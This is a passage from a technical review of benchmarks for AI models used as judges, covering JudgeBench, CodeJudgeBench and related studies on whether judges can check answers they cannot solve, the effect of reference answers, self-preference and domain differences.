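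Qwen3.6-27B scored 90.9% here but only 72.3% in Li and colleagues' test, mostly because failed outputs counted against it there. The published percentages imply that the model returned a usable verdict on 289 of the 350 pairs and was right on 253, or 87.5% of the usable verdicts. Some outputs broke the required format, and others failed because of generation errors or limits on the hosting service.

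On JudgeBench, 17% of the model's calls failed, compared with about 2% on the rest of the study's material. The failures may have fallen on the hardest pairs, in which case 87.5% is too generous. The model would have scored about 81% if it had guessed on all 61 missing pairs, and 89.7% if it had judged them all correctly. The 72.3% is far too low as a measure of the model's ability to judge, but it matters to a developer who plans to use that hosting service, because a missing verdict is of no use.

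Qwen3.5-27B shows a similar but smaller gap, 77.4% against 88.3%. Failed outputs can't explain this one, because all or nearly all of its base responses on the pairs were usable. Li and colleagues had switched off the model's thinking, which may partly explain the gap.

### Benchmarks with more room

The 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were once the harder JudgeBench set, with a best score of 53.9% in 2024. GPT-6 Astra has now judged about 95% of them correctly in Li and colleagues' live test, with 95 of 100 right in one subset and 94.7% of the other 170. It scored slightly lower on GPT-4o's pairs, so switching to the Claude set doesn't make the test harder for this judge.

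Judges make somewhat more errors on PPE, a benchmark for reward models published in 2025, than on JudgeBench. Each of its correctness pairs also consists of two answers from the same model, labelled by an automatic checker. Li and colleagues drew 500 pairs from five sources covering exam questions, mathematics, science, code and precise formatting instructions, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 88% on them. Kimi-K3 scored 80.9% on the PPE correctness pairs in Cao and colleagues' collection, almost 13 points below its JudgeBench score. Without an audit of the labels, we can't say how much of the remaining error comes from the judges and how much from wrong labels.

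In RewardBench 2, the judge must choose the best of four answers, which is harder than choosing between two. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly on 75% and Skywork-Reward-V2 on 79%. These scores aren't comparable to scores on pairs, because a judge that was right in 91% of independent two-way comparisons would choose the best of four answers only about 75% of the time. When Cao and colleagues converted RewardBench 2 into pairs, Kimi-K3 scored 94.4%.

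In Cao and colleagues' study, judges scored lowest on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can tell how well answers follow instructions. Kimi-K3 was the best of the 21 judges with 73.8%, and nine scored below 50%, so judges clearly have room to improve on it. But it tests a different skill from JudgeBench, and some of its labels may be disputable, so it complements JudgeBench rather than replacing it.

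A judge can also score low because of the task or the labels. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 free-form responses without any reference material and asked whether each contained a false claim. The best judge agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Such a test can't rank judges until someone shows that the labels are right and that a judge could know the answers. For testing correctness, the more promising successors to JudgeBench keep its design but use harder questions for which a program or an expert can still determine the right answer.

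### Which judges JudgeBench still separates

JudgeBench can no longer rank the two strongest judges that Li and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 326 pairs right when shown the two answers in a single order. When a judge had to be right in both orders, GPT-6 Astra led by four pairs, which is too small a difference to matter.

There is also little room for scores to rise. In a blinded check by Li and colleagues' own team, people confirmed the label on only five of GPT-6 Astra's 24 single-order errors. They sided with GPT-6 Astra on two and could not choose between the answers on the other 17. If they were right, a judge that avoided every clear mistake would get about five more pairs right than GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 1.4 points. Any further gain would depend largely on matching labels that people could not confirm.

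Testers can still distinguish slightly weaker judges if they use both orders. GPT-6 Astra failed on 25 pairs by this measure and GPT-5.4 on 41. Even if the two judges failed on none of the same pairs, which is the least favorable case for the comparison, the difference of 16 pairs would lie just outside the 95% interval. In a single order the difference is eight pairs, and we can't tell from the published totals whether it is significant.

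The benchmark is most useful for judges that use little or no reasoning, small open models, reward models and judges that return only a verdict. Their both-orders scores in the 2026 table range from 52% to 74%, and many of the differences are far larger than the sampling error. Developers with many answers to compare and a limited budget are also likely to consider these judges. The pairs have been public since 2024 and may have entered a model's training data, so a high score is less reliable than a low score from a judge that returned usable verdicts.

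## Whether a judge can check an answer it could not produce

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand can mean trying 24 primes in turn. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication: 89 × 97 is 8,633, while 79 × 107 is 8,453. A model could judge these two answers correctly even if it could never have found the factors itself. But if the question is when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the answers are 1494 and 1479, the year of an earlier treaty between them, a model that can't recall the date has no similar way to check. Seeing the right year may help it recognize the answer, as the options in a multiple-choice exam sometimes help students, but otherwise it can only guess.

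People commonly expect checking to be easier than solving, and the factoring example supports this. The treaty example supports the opposite expectation, that a model unable to answer a question won't recognise the right answer either. Tan and colleagues relied on a version of this second expectation when they built JudgeBench from questions that GPT-4o answered unreliably.

Most hard pairs fall between the two examples, and how easily a judge can check them depends largely on what the answers contain. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a logic puzzle about three people standing in a line, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby. The task is to find one person's hobby. A judge can check an answer against the clues one at a time if it gives everyone's place and attributes, but has to solve the puzzle if the answer gives only the hobby.

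Judging a pair is also easier than judging a single answer. A judge has to check every step of a long proof to accept it, but only has to find one false step to reject it. When exactly one of two answers is correct, a judge that finds a definite error in one can choose the other without checking it.

### The same models as solvers and judges

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the 350 JudgeBench questions, then compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the expected score of a model that judged correctly on every question it had solved and flipped a coin for each verdict on the rest.

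| Model | Solved | Judged correctly in both orders | Expected from solving plus coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 55.2% |

The models rank in the same order at judging the pairs as at solving the questions, and for three of them the two scores differ by at most two points. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. The overall scores match closely, but the two scores diverge in opposite directions on code and mathematics.

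The two percentages are not directly comparable, however, because guessing helps a judge more than a solver. A solver that guesses on a ten-option question succeeds one time in ten, and a guessed program almost never works. A judge that flips a coin for each order is right in both orders a quarter of the time. Gemini scores almost seven points higher as a judge than as a solver, but this does not show that checking is easier, because coin flips on the questions it failed to solve should have added about 15 points.

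The last column depends on how a judge behaves when it is unsure. If GPT-4o always chose the first answer when unsure, its expected score would be 54.6%, the same as its score as a solver. If it instead stuck to one of the two answers for an irrelevant reason, its expected score would be 77.3%. Its actual score of 56.6% could therefore mean that it was slightly better at judging than at solving, or much worse.

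JudgeBench contains only questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This selection pushes GPT-4o's score as a solver towards the middle, whatever its general ability. It also means that GPT-4o had produced a correct answer to every question at least once, so its results can't show how it judges answers it could not produce. The other three models' answers did not affect the selection, so their results are easier to interpret.

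The judging prompt probably strengthened the link. Tan and colleagues used the Arena-Hard prompt from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), so each judge had to compare both candidates with its own answer. A judge whose own answer is wrong and matches the wrong candidate will probably choose that candidate in both orders, which is worse than guessing at random. This may be why all four models scored 8 to 11 points below the values in the last column.

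Similar totals don't show that a model succeeded at both tasks on the same questions. GPT-4o solved 191 questions and judged 198 pairs correctly, but it could have done both on as few as 39 questions or as many as 191. To find out whether a judge can check what it can't solve, testers have to split its verdicts by whether it solved each question.

### An early test on mathematics and logic puzzles

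White and colleagues tested this in a small experiment in 2024. They had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, mark answers one at a time as correct or incorrect. Some answers were its own and the rest came from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from two American mathematics competitions (the AMC 12 and the harder AIME), a British one (the SMC) and a set of logic puzzles like the one about the three people in a line.

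| Answers by | Test | Answers that were correct | GPT-4 Turbo's error rate as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AMC 12 | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AIME | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SMC | 70.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Logic puzzles | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | AMC 12 | 56.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | AIME | 6.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | SMC | 58.8% | 29.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Logic puzzles | 34.0% | 46.0% |

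The 10.3% error rate is the lowest, but only 6.9% of those answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have made fewer mistakes. In five of the eight rows, a judge that gave every answer the same verdict would have beaten GPT-4 Turbo, provided it knew whether correct or incorrect answers were more common. Pairs avoid this problem because each contains exactly one correct answer.

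White and colleagues also report how many answers GPT-4 Turbo accepted. On the logic puzzles, it accepted about 84% of its own correct answers and 58% of its own incorrect ones. The incorrect answers were all to puzzles it had just failed to solve. It rejected 42% of them, so it could detect some of its mistakes, but a judge that accepts most of the incorrect answers it is shown is unreliable.

White and colleagues call the study preliminary and note that a more detailed prompt might change the result. The samples were also small, and apparently included only 17 questions from the SMC. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger judges have replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

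### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer is a solution that the judge receives along with the answers it has to assess. White and colleagues expected a judge with the true solution to have no trouble with hard questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how far this holds and what happens when the judge writes the reference itself.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each question and its solution. One question is about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. Under the simplified treatment for low-value assets, the company spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so nine months' worth, or $7,875, falls in 2023. A judge that doesn't know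 this rule may find a more complicated treatment equally convincing. If the judge is given the solution, it mostly has to check whether an answer arrives at $7,875.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues had used to compare GPT-4 with human voters. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to these questions, and Krumdick and colleagues corrected the 15 that had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

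Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear verdict, then formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Five of the models then served as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie. The judges worked with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one.

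The table shows agreement with the human markers as Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
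| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had failed. If GPT-4o never contradicted itself, its 0.30 would mean that it chose correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 89% on the questions it had answered correctly. Failed questions are likely to be harder in other ways too, so the split alone doesn't prove that missing knowledge was the cause. The human references are stronger evidence, because they raised GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs, which shows that it could compare the responses once it knew the solution. *Reference-Guided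 Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models given a reference could judge accurately on questions they had answered wrongly.

Writing its own solution helped a judge only on questions it could solve. On questions the judge failed, agreement fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi-4. Telling a judge to solve the problem first is therefore risky, because it may compare the answers with a wrong solution.

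Even without a reference, four of the five judges did somewhat better than chance on questions they had failed. They may have been checking the answers, but the two responses in each pair came from different models, and one of them was Gemma 2 2B, which answered only 35% of the finance questions correctly. The judges may just have recognised the weaker model's work, so pairs from a single model would be a harder test. Krumdick and colleagues accept that large differences in quality can make their pairs fairly easy.

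The researchers also edited the human references to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 with the correct human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. Judges given a wrong reference tended to reject correct responses, although a few identified the error and disregarded the reference. GPT-4o's own solutions, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave 0.61. This is close to the figure for human references, and the solutions are much cheaper to produce, so having someone check the reference matters most.

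*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) separates the effect of a reference answer from that of background information. On the same 500 cases, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background information and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of the reference's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats it. For the same reason, references suit questions with one acceptable answer. Summaries can be good in many ways, and when the judge had to find errors in them, a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as wrong, though this effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

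Testers can find out why a judge fails on hard pairs by running the same pairs with and without verified reference solutions. Errors that disappear when the judge has a reference probably came from an inability to verify the content, while those that remain are more likely to involve style, the prompt or a faulty label. This separation is imperfect because a reference may also draw the judge's attention away from style, so some of the errors that disappear may have been about style. And if the reference comes from the same faulty answer key as the label, the judge's score will rise because it has copied the mistake. The main score should come from the run without references unless the judge will also have references when it is deployed.

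### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that gets a question wrong may also have to compare its own answer with another model's correct one. In a study of self-preference, Chen and colleagues had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and short programs. Each judge compared the answers in both orders. For the main measurements, they kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

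Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. On mathematics, when the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, preferred its own answer, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on facts.

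These results conflict less than they seem to. If a judge always picked its own answer without reading either one, and that answer was correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, its accuracy as a judge would be 95%. Its choices in favor of itself would also be justified 95% of the time, yet it would pick its own answer in all five pairs where that answer was wrong. A weaker solver with the same habit would score lower as a judge, so the correlation between solving and judging could appear even if none of the judges checked anything. The real judges were not this extreme, but the example shows why the 86% is better evidence of how well they check answers than the 96.6%.

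The 86% still doesn't show that the model favors its answer because the answer is its own. The model made the mistake once, so it might also accept the same mistake in an answer from another source. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* links self-preference to self-recognition, but its evidence came from summaries, which have no single right answer, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

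In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They took the questions on which a judge had given the worse answer and replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model. The judge then compared this substitute with the same better answer. If the judge favors its own work, it should choose its own bad answer more often than the substitute.

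On a multiple-choice reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The difference was small but statistically significant. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30.0%, which was 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, including some with no checkable answers, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

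Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from the judge's difficulty with the question. The errors still matter, because accepting a wrong answer does the same damage whoever wrote it. The control may also hide some self-preference. Models often make the same mistake, especially when there are only a few options, so the substitute answer may repeat the judge's own wrong answer in different words. A judge that favors its own conclusion would then favor both versions, and the comparison would show no self-preference.

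The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias that remained after their control. Both findings can be true if reasoning helps a judge recognize wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

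### Whether the link holds for reasoning models

The four models in the JudgeBench comparison all date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so their results don't show whether solving and judging are as closely linked in the models that now lead the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's score of 92.9% as a judge doesn't show this either without its score as a solver on the same questions.

Either result is plausible. A reasoning model can solve the question while thinking and then look for the matching answer, which would keep its ability to judge closely linked to its ability to solve. It can also use the extra time to substitute a result back into an equation or trace a program on a small input. These checks would let it verify some answers it couldn't have found, as in the factoring example, but would help little with a date it can't recall.

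A direct test would go as follows:

1. Have the judge answer each question ten times, without showing it any candidate answers.
2. Group the questions by how often it succeeds.
3. Have it judge same-model pairs written by a different model, in both orders and without a reference.
4. Report correct, wrong and contradictory pairs separately for each group.

The most important questions are those the judge never solves itself. If its consistent verdicts on them are right much more than half the time, it can check answers it could not produce, at least for that kind of question. If they are right only about half the time, it can't. Ten attempts are not quite enough to be sure that a model can't solve a question, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. With 30 attempts, that would happen about 4% of the time.

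## How judging differs for facts, logic, mathematics and code

RewardBench contains pairs of programs in which one has a bug that a reader can see in the text. Li and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 Astra both chose the correct program in 99% to 100% of these pairs. JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs come from programming contests, and a judge has to work out what each program does. JEV chose correctly on nine fewer of these pairs than GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 21.4 percentage points.

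Li and colleagues distinguish between verdicts a judge can read off the text and verdicts it has to derive. Comparing JEV with GPT-6 Astra helps measure this difference, because JEV returns a verdict without written reasoning, while GPT-6 Astra can work through a problem first. Across several benchmarks, JEV scores within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, on refusals and on factual answers that come with the evidence. It trails by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles.

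Faulty labels don't explain these gaps. Where the two judges disagreed on JudgeBench, the team's blinded reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 27 logic pairs, nine coding pairs and seven mathematics pairs, and never with JEV in those subjects. But the gaps may reflect differences in knowledge as well as reasoning.

The results for o3-mini don't have that problem, because only its thinking time changed. The table gives the both-orders accuracy that Tan and colleagues measured on JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs.

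| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% |

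Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to high cut its errors from 30 to 10 in reasoning, from seven to none in coding, and from nine to seven in mathematics, but only from 57 to 50 in knowledge. Extra thinking removed most of the errors on puzzles and programs, which a judge can check by working through them, but a much smaller share of the errors on questions that depend on what the model knows.

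### Facts

> Illustrative question: Which enzyme separates the two strands of DNA during replication?
>
> Answer A: Helicase. It moves along the DNA and pulls the strands apart.
>
> Answer B: Topoisomerase. It relieves the twisting strain in the double helix ahead of the replication fork.

Answer A is correct. The explanation in answer B is true of topoisomerase, so a judge that checks each sentence on its own finds no error. Choosing correctly requires knowing which enzyme does which job, which can't be worked out by calculation. Misleading answers to factual questions often name something closely related to the right answer and describe it accurately.

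If the judge receives a passage about replication, it can check an answer on that topic by reading. On 3,000 short answers with supporting evidence, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 Astra 88.4%. Longer text is harder to check, even with the source. Three judges, including JEV, agreed with the dataset's labels on 69% to 70% of summaries when they had the original document. On general responses without any source, they did little better than guessing, yet gave their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. The missing source may not account for the whole drop, because the two samples also differ in content and people labelled only the general responses.

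For multiple-choice questions, an automatic checker only has to match a letter. It does this reliably, apart from the format errors that Tan and colleagues filtered out. However, it can't detect a mistake in the answer key or a lucky guess. Free-form answers are harder to grade because a correct fact can be worded in many ways. When Li and colleagues presented 40 questions as free responses instead of multiple choice, JEV's agreement with the labels fell from 100% to 92.5%, partly because some answers that meant the same as the correct one were labeled incorrect.

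JudgeBench's knowledge category includes physics and chemistry questions that need calculation as well as recall, such as the one about the noisy channel, so some of its pairs belong with mathematics.

### Logic puzzles

> Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev ran a race with no ties. Ben finished immediately after Cleo, Ana finished ahead of Dev, and Dev was not last. Who came third? **Answer A:** Dev wasn't last, and Ana was ahead of Dev, so Ana wasn't last either. Cleo finished immediately ahead of Ben, so Ben was last and Cleo was third. **Answer B:** Cleo finished immediately ahead of Ben, and Ana beat Dev. This gives the order Cleo, Ben, Ana, Dev, so Ana was third.

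Answer A is correct. The order in answer B satisfies the first two clues but breaks the last one, which the answer leaves out. To find the error, a judge must test the order against every clue, including any missing from the answer. Answer B's reasoning about the first two clues is accurate, so a judge that only follows that reasoning may accept the answer.

The gap between JEV and GPT-6 Astra is largest on reasoning, at 68.4% against 95.9%. These percentages match 67 and 94 correct judgments on JudgeBench's 98 reasoning pairs. The sample is small, but a difference of 27 pairs is far more than chance would produce. A puzzle can have many clues, and a judge that must answer at once can't write down which ones it has checked.

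Logic puzzles have the most trustworthy labels of the four subjects. For example, a program can list all 24 finishing orders for a four-runner race and confirm that only one fits the clues. The remaining risk is ambiguous wording, such as "after" where the writer meant "immediately after".

### Mathematics

> This pair of answers responds to the question "What is the smallest value of (x + 1/x)(x + 4/x) for positive x?" **Answer A:** Multiplying out gives x² + 4/x² + 5. For positive x, x² + 4/x² is at least 4, and it equals 4 at x = √2, so the smallest value is 9. **Answer B:** For positive x, x + 1/x is at least 2 and x + 4/x is at least 4. The product is therefore at least 8, so the smallest value is 8.

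Answer A is correct. Only the last statement in answer B is false. The product is at least 8 but never equals 8, because the first factor equals 2 only at x = 1 and the second equals 4 only at x = 2. A judge that confirms each inequality must still check whether the conclusion follows from them. Misleading derivations often have an unjustified step like this between true statements, and it looks like the steps around it.

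The gap between JEV and GPT-6 Astra on mathematics pairs was 6.0 points on RewardBench, 7.5 on JudgeBench and 16.1 on RM-Bench. These differences don't reflect mathematics alone, because style can reveal the correct solution in RewardBench's pairs but favors the wrong one in some of RM-Bench's.

A program can compare a final answer with the answer key almost without error, as long as it recognizes equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. But it can't assess the derivation. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but a final-answer checker would accept the result because 1/4 is correct.

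### Code

> Illustration. Given a non-empty list of numbers, find the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers.
>
> Answer A:
> ```python
> best = cur = nums[0]
> for x in nums[1:]:
>     cur = max(x, cur + x)
>     best = max(best, cur)
> ```
> Answer B:
> ```python
> best = cur = 0
> for x in nums:
>     cur = max(0, cur + x)
>     best = max(best, cur)
> ```

Both programs store their result in `best`. For the list 4, −1, 3, they both give 6. For −3, −1, −2, answer A correctly gives −1, but answer B gives 0, which is not the sum of any run in the list. To find the error, a judge has to think of a list with only negative numbers and trace the program on it. Answer B is tidy and works on most inputs, which is typical of a misleading program.

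*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on whether programs satisfied stated properties, without letting them reason at length. All 14 recognized more than 84% of the cases in which the property held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized 98.3% of the cases in which the property held and 92.0% of the violations.

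An LLM then sorted the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the judge had overlooked the input that triggers the bug, and in 27% it had noticed the bug but then dismissed it. Another 19% came from incorrect reasoning. These shares depend on how the sorting LLM interpreted the judges' explanations.

Unit tests can miss the same kind of error. Suppose a checker runs answer B on 30 random lists of ten numbers, each number equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that at least one list is entirely negative is about 3%, so answer B would usually pass. A failed test is strong evidence that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is right, but passing shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried. In a coding pair, the label on the incorrect program is therefore more reliable than the label on the correct one.

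### Are mathematical errors easier to find than bugs?

Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs of answers. The models did better at judging than at solving in mathematics, but worse in coding. The researchers suggest that coding problems are harder to evaluate and that logical errors in mathematics are generally easier to spot.

The published table appears to swap Llama 3.1 405B's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics. It lists 67.86% for reasoning and 63.27% for mathematics, which correspond to 38 of 56 pairs and 62 of 98. But the mathematics set is the one with 56 pairs, and the reasoning set has 98. After the correction, Llama's judging score in mathematics exceeds its solving score by only 1.8 points, or one pair, instead of 6.4 points.

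The table below uses the corrected figure. The "expected" columns again show the result if a model judges correctly on the questions it solved and guesses at random on the rest.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Maths: expected | Code: solved | Code: judged | Code: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 70.5% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 91.1% |
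| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 53.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 73.2% |

In mathematics, two models beat the expected score and two fell short, so scoring higher at judging than at solving is weak evidence that errors are easy to find. In coding, all four fell at least 20 points short, so they could often write a working program but still fail to recognize one.

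A better explanation is that a judge's own solution helps it more in mathematics than in coding. The prompt in this experiment told the judge to answer the question first. In mathematics, it could then pick the candidate with the same final answer, without finding the other candidate's mistake. Two correct programs can look completely different, so comparing the candidates with its own program doesn't show the judge which one works. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. It judged five more mathematics pairs correctly with this prompt than with the bare prompt, but no more coding pairs.

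Whether bugs are harder to detect than mathematical errors also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at high effort both scored higher in coding than in mathematics. Models that can trace a program at length find many bugs. Reward models, which can't do this, did badly, and four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% in coding. However, JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, which is too few to compare code judges closely.

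### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built a much larger set of 5,352 pairs. They started from the 1,055 contest problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench, published between May 2023 and April 2025, and turned them into three tasks:

- Code generation (2,103 pairs). The judge sees a problem and two programs, of which one passes every unit test and the other fails at least one.
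- Code repair (2,409 pairs). The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes. Unit tests again decide which one is correct.
- Test generation (840 pairs). The judge sees a problem and two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and has to say which output is right.

Seven models wrote the programs for code generation, and three of them also wrote the answers for the other two tasks. As in JudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues dropped problems where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. For test generation, they compared each output with the recorded one, which avoids the problem of incomplete unit tests.

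The two test cases in a pair have different inputs, so the judge has to work out the correct output for at least one of them by hand. It can't just choose between two outputs for the same input.

The researchers tested 26 judges. They prompted general-purpose models to write their own solution first and didn't allow ties. For models trained to judge, they used the developers' prompts. Accuracy is the average over both orders of the answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows nine of the judges.

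| Judge | Kind | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, tuned for judging | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
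| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Tuned for judging | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Reward model for code | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

Reasoning models did best, and the small Qwen3-8B beat a fine-tuned judge almost nine times its size. Training a reasoning model to judge did not always help. RM-R1-32B, which was trained this way, scored nearly ten points below Qwen3-32B, perhaps because its training data contained little code, though the two models also had different prompts. Test generation was the hardest task for most judges because they have only a derivation to read, not a program.

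The benchmark also divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many top judges got a pair right, so the hard group contains the pairs on which those judges happened to fail. Several strong judges score below 50% on the hard pairs, but this doesn't mean that wrong programs mislead them more often than not. The groups are suitable for testing new judges, but the original judges' scores on them are partly circular.

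Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first in code generation and the second in code repair. A judge with a 14-point difference must change its choice on at least 14% of the pairs when the order is swapped. If a pair counted as correct only when the judge was right in both orders, the judge's accuracy would be at least seven points below the benchmark's reported average.

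Accuracy depended even more on which model wrote the programs. Averaged over 12 judges, accuracy in code generation was 79.5% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sets cover different problems, which may explain part of the difference, but the pattern agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. The gap was much larger for some judges than for others, and QwQ-32B scored 88.2% on Claude's programs but 61.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

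Comments and explanations raised the judges' average score slightly. The 12 judges averaged 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and 69.3% with the comments removed as well. Jiang and colleagues recommend showing the full response, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with only the code, at 82.0% against 80.6%. Explanations can help a judge follow a program, but they can also contain false claims about it.

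Scoring the programs separately produced many ties. When QwQ-32B rated each program from 1 to 5, the correct program scored higher in 46.1% of pairs and lower in 7.3%, and the two tied in 46.6%. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 76.9% for direct comparison. When the scores differed, QwQ-32B was right 86% of the time, though those were probably the easier pairs. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the incorrect program the higher score more often than the correct one.

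In a revised version of the benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that judges were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments, neither of which affects what a program does. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar weakness more directly by asking 17 models to predict a program's output. Misleading text in the code cut performance by 23.2% on average, or by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Testers can build style-crossed pairs for code by adding the same reassuring comment to the correct program in some pairs and to the wrong one in others.

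### Reviewing code in real projects

Contest programs are short and have precise specifications. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested coding models on 5,600 requests for changes to 140 real Python projects. In one experiment, models had to accept or reject a finished implementation without knowing who had written it. These reviewers, which included GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time.

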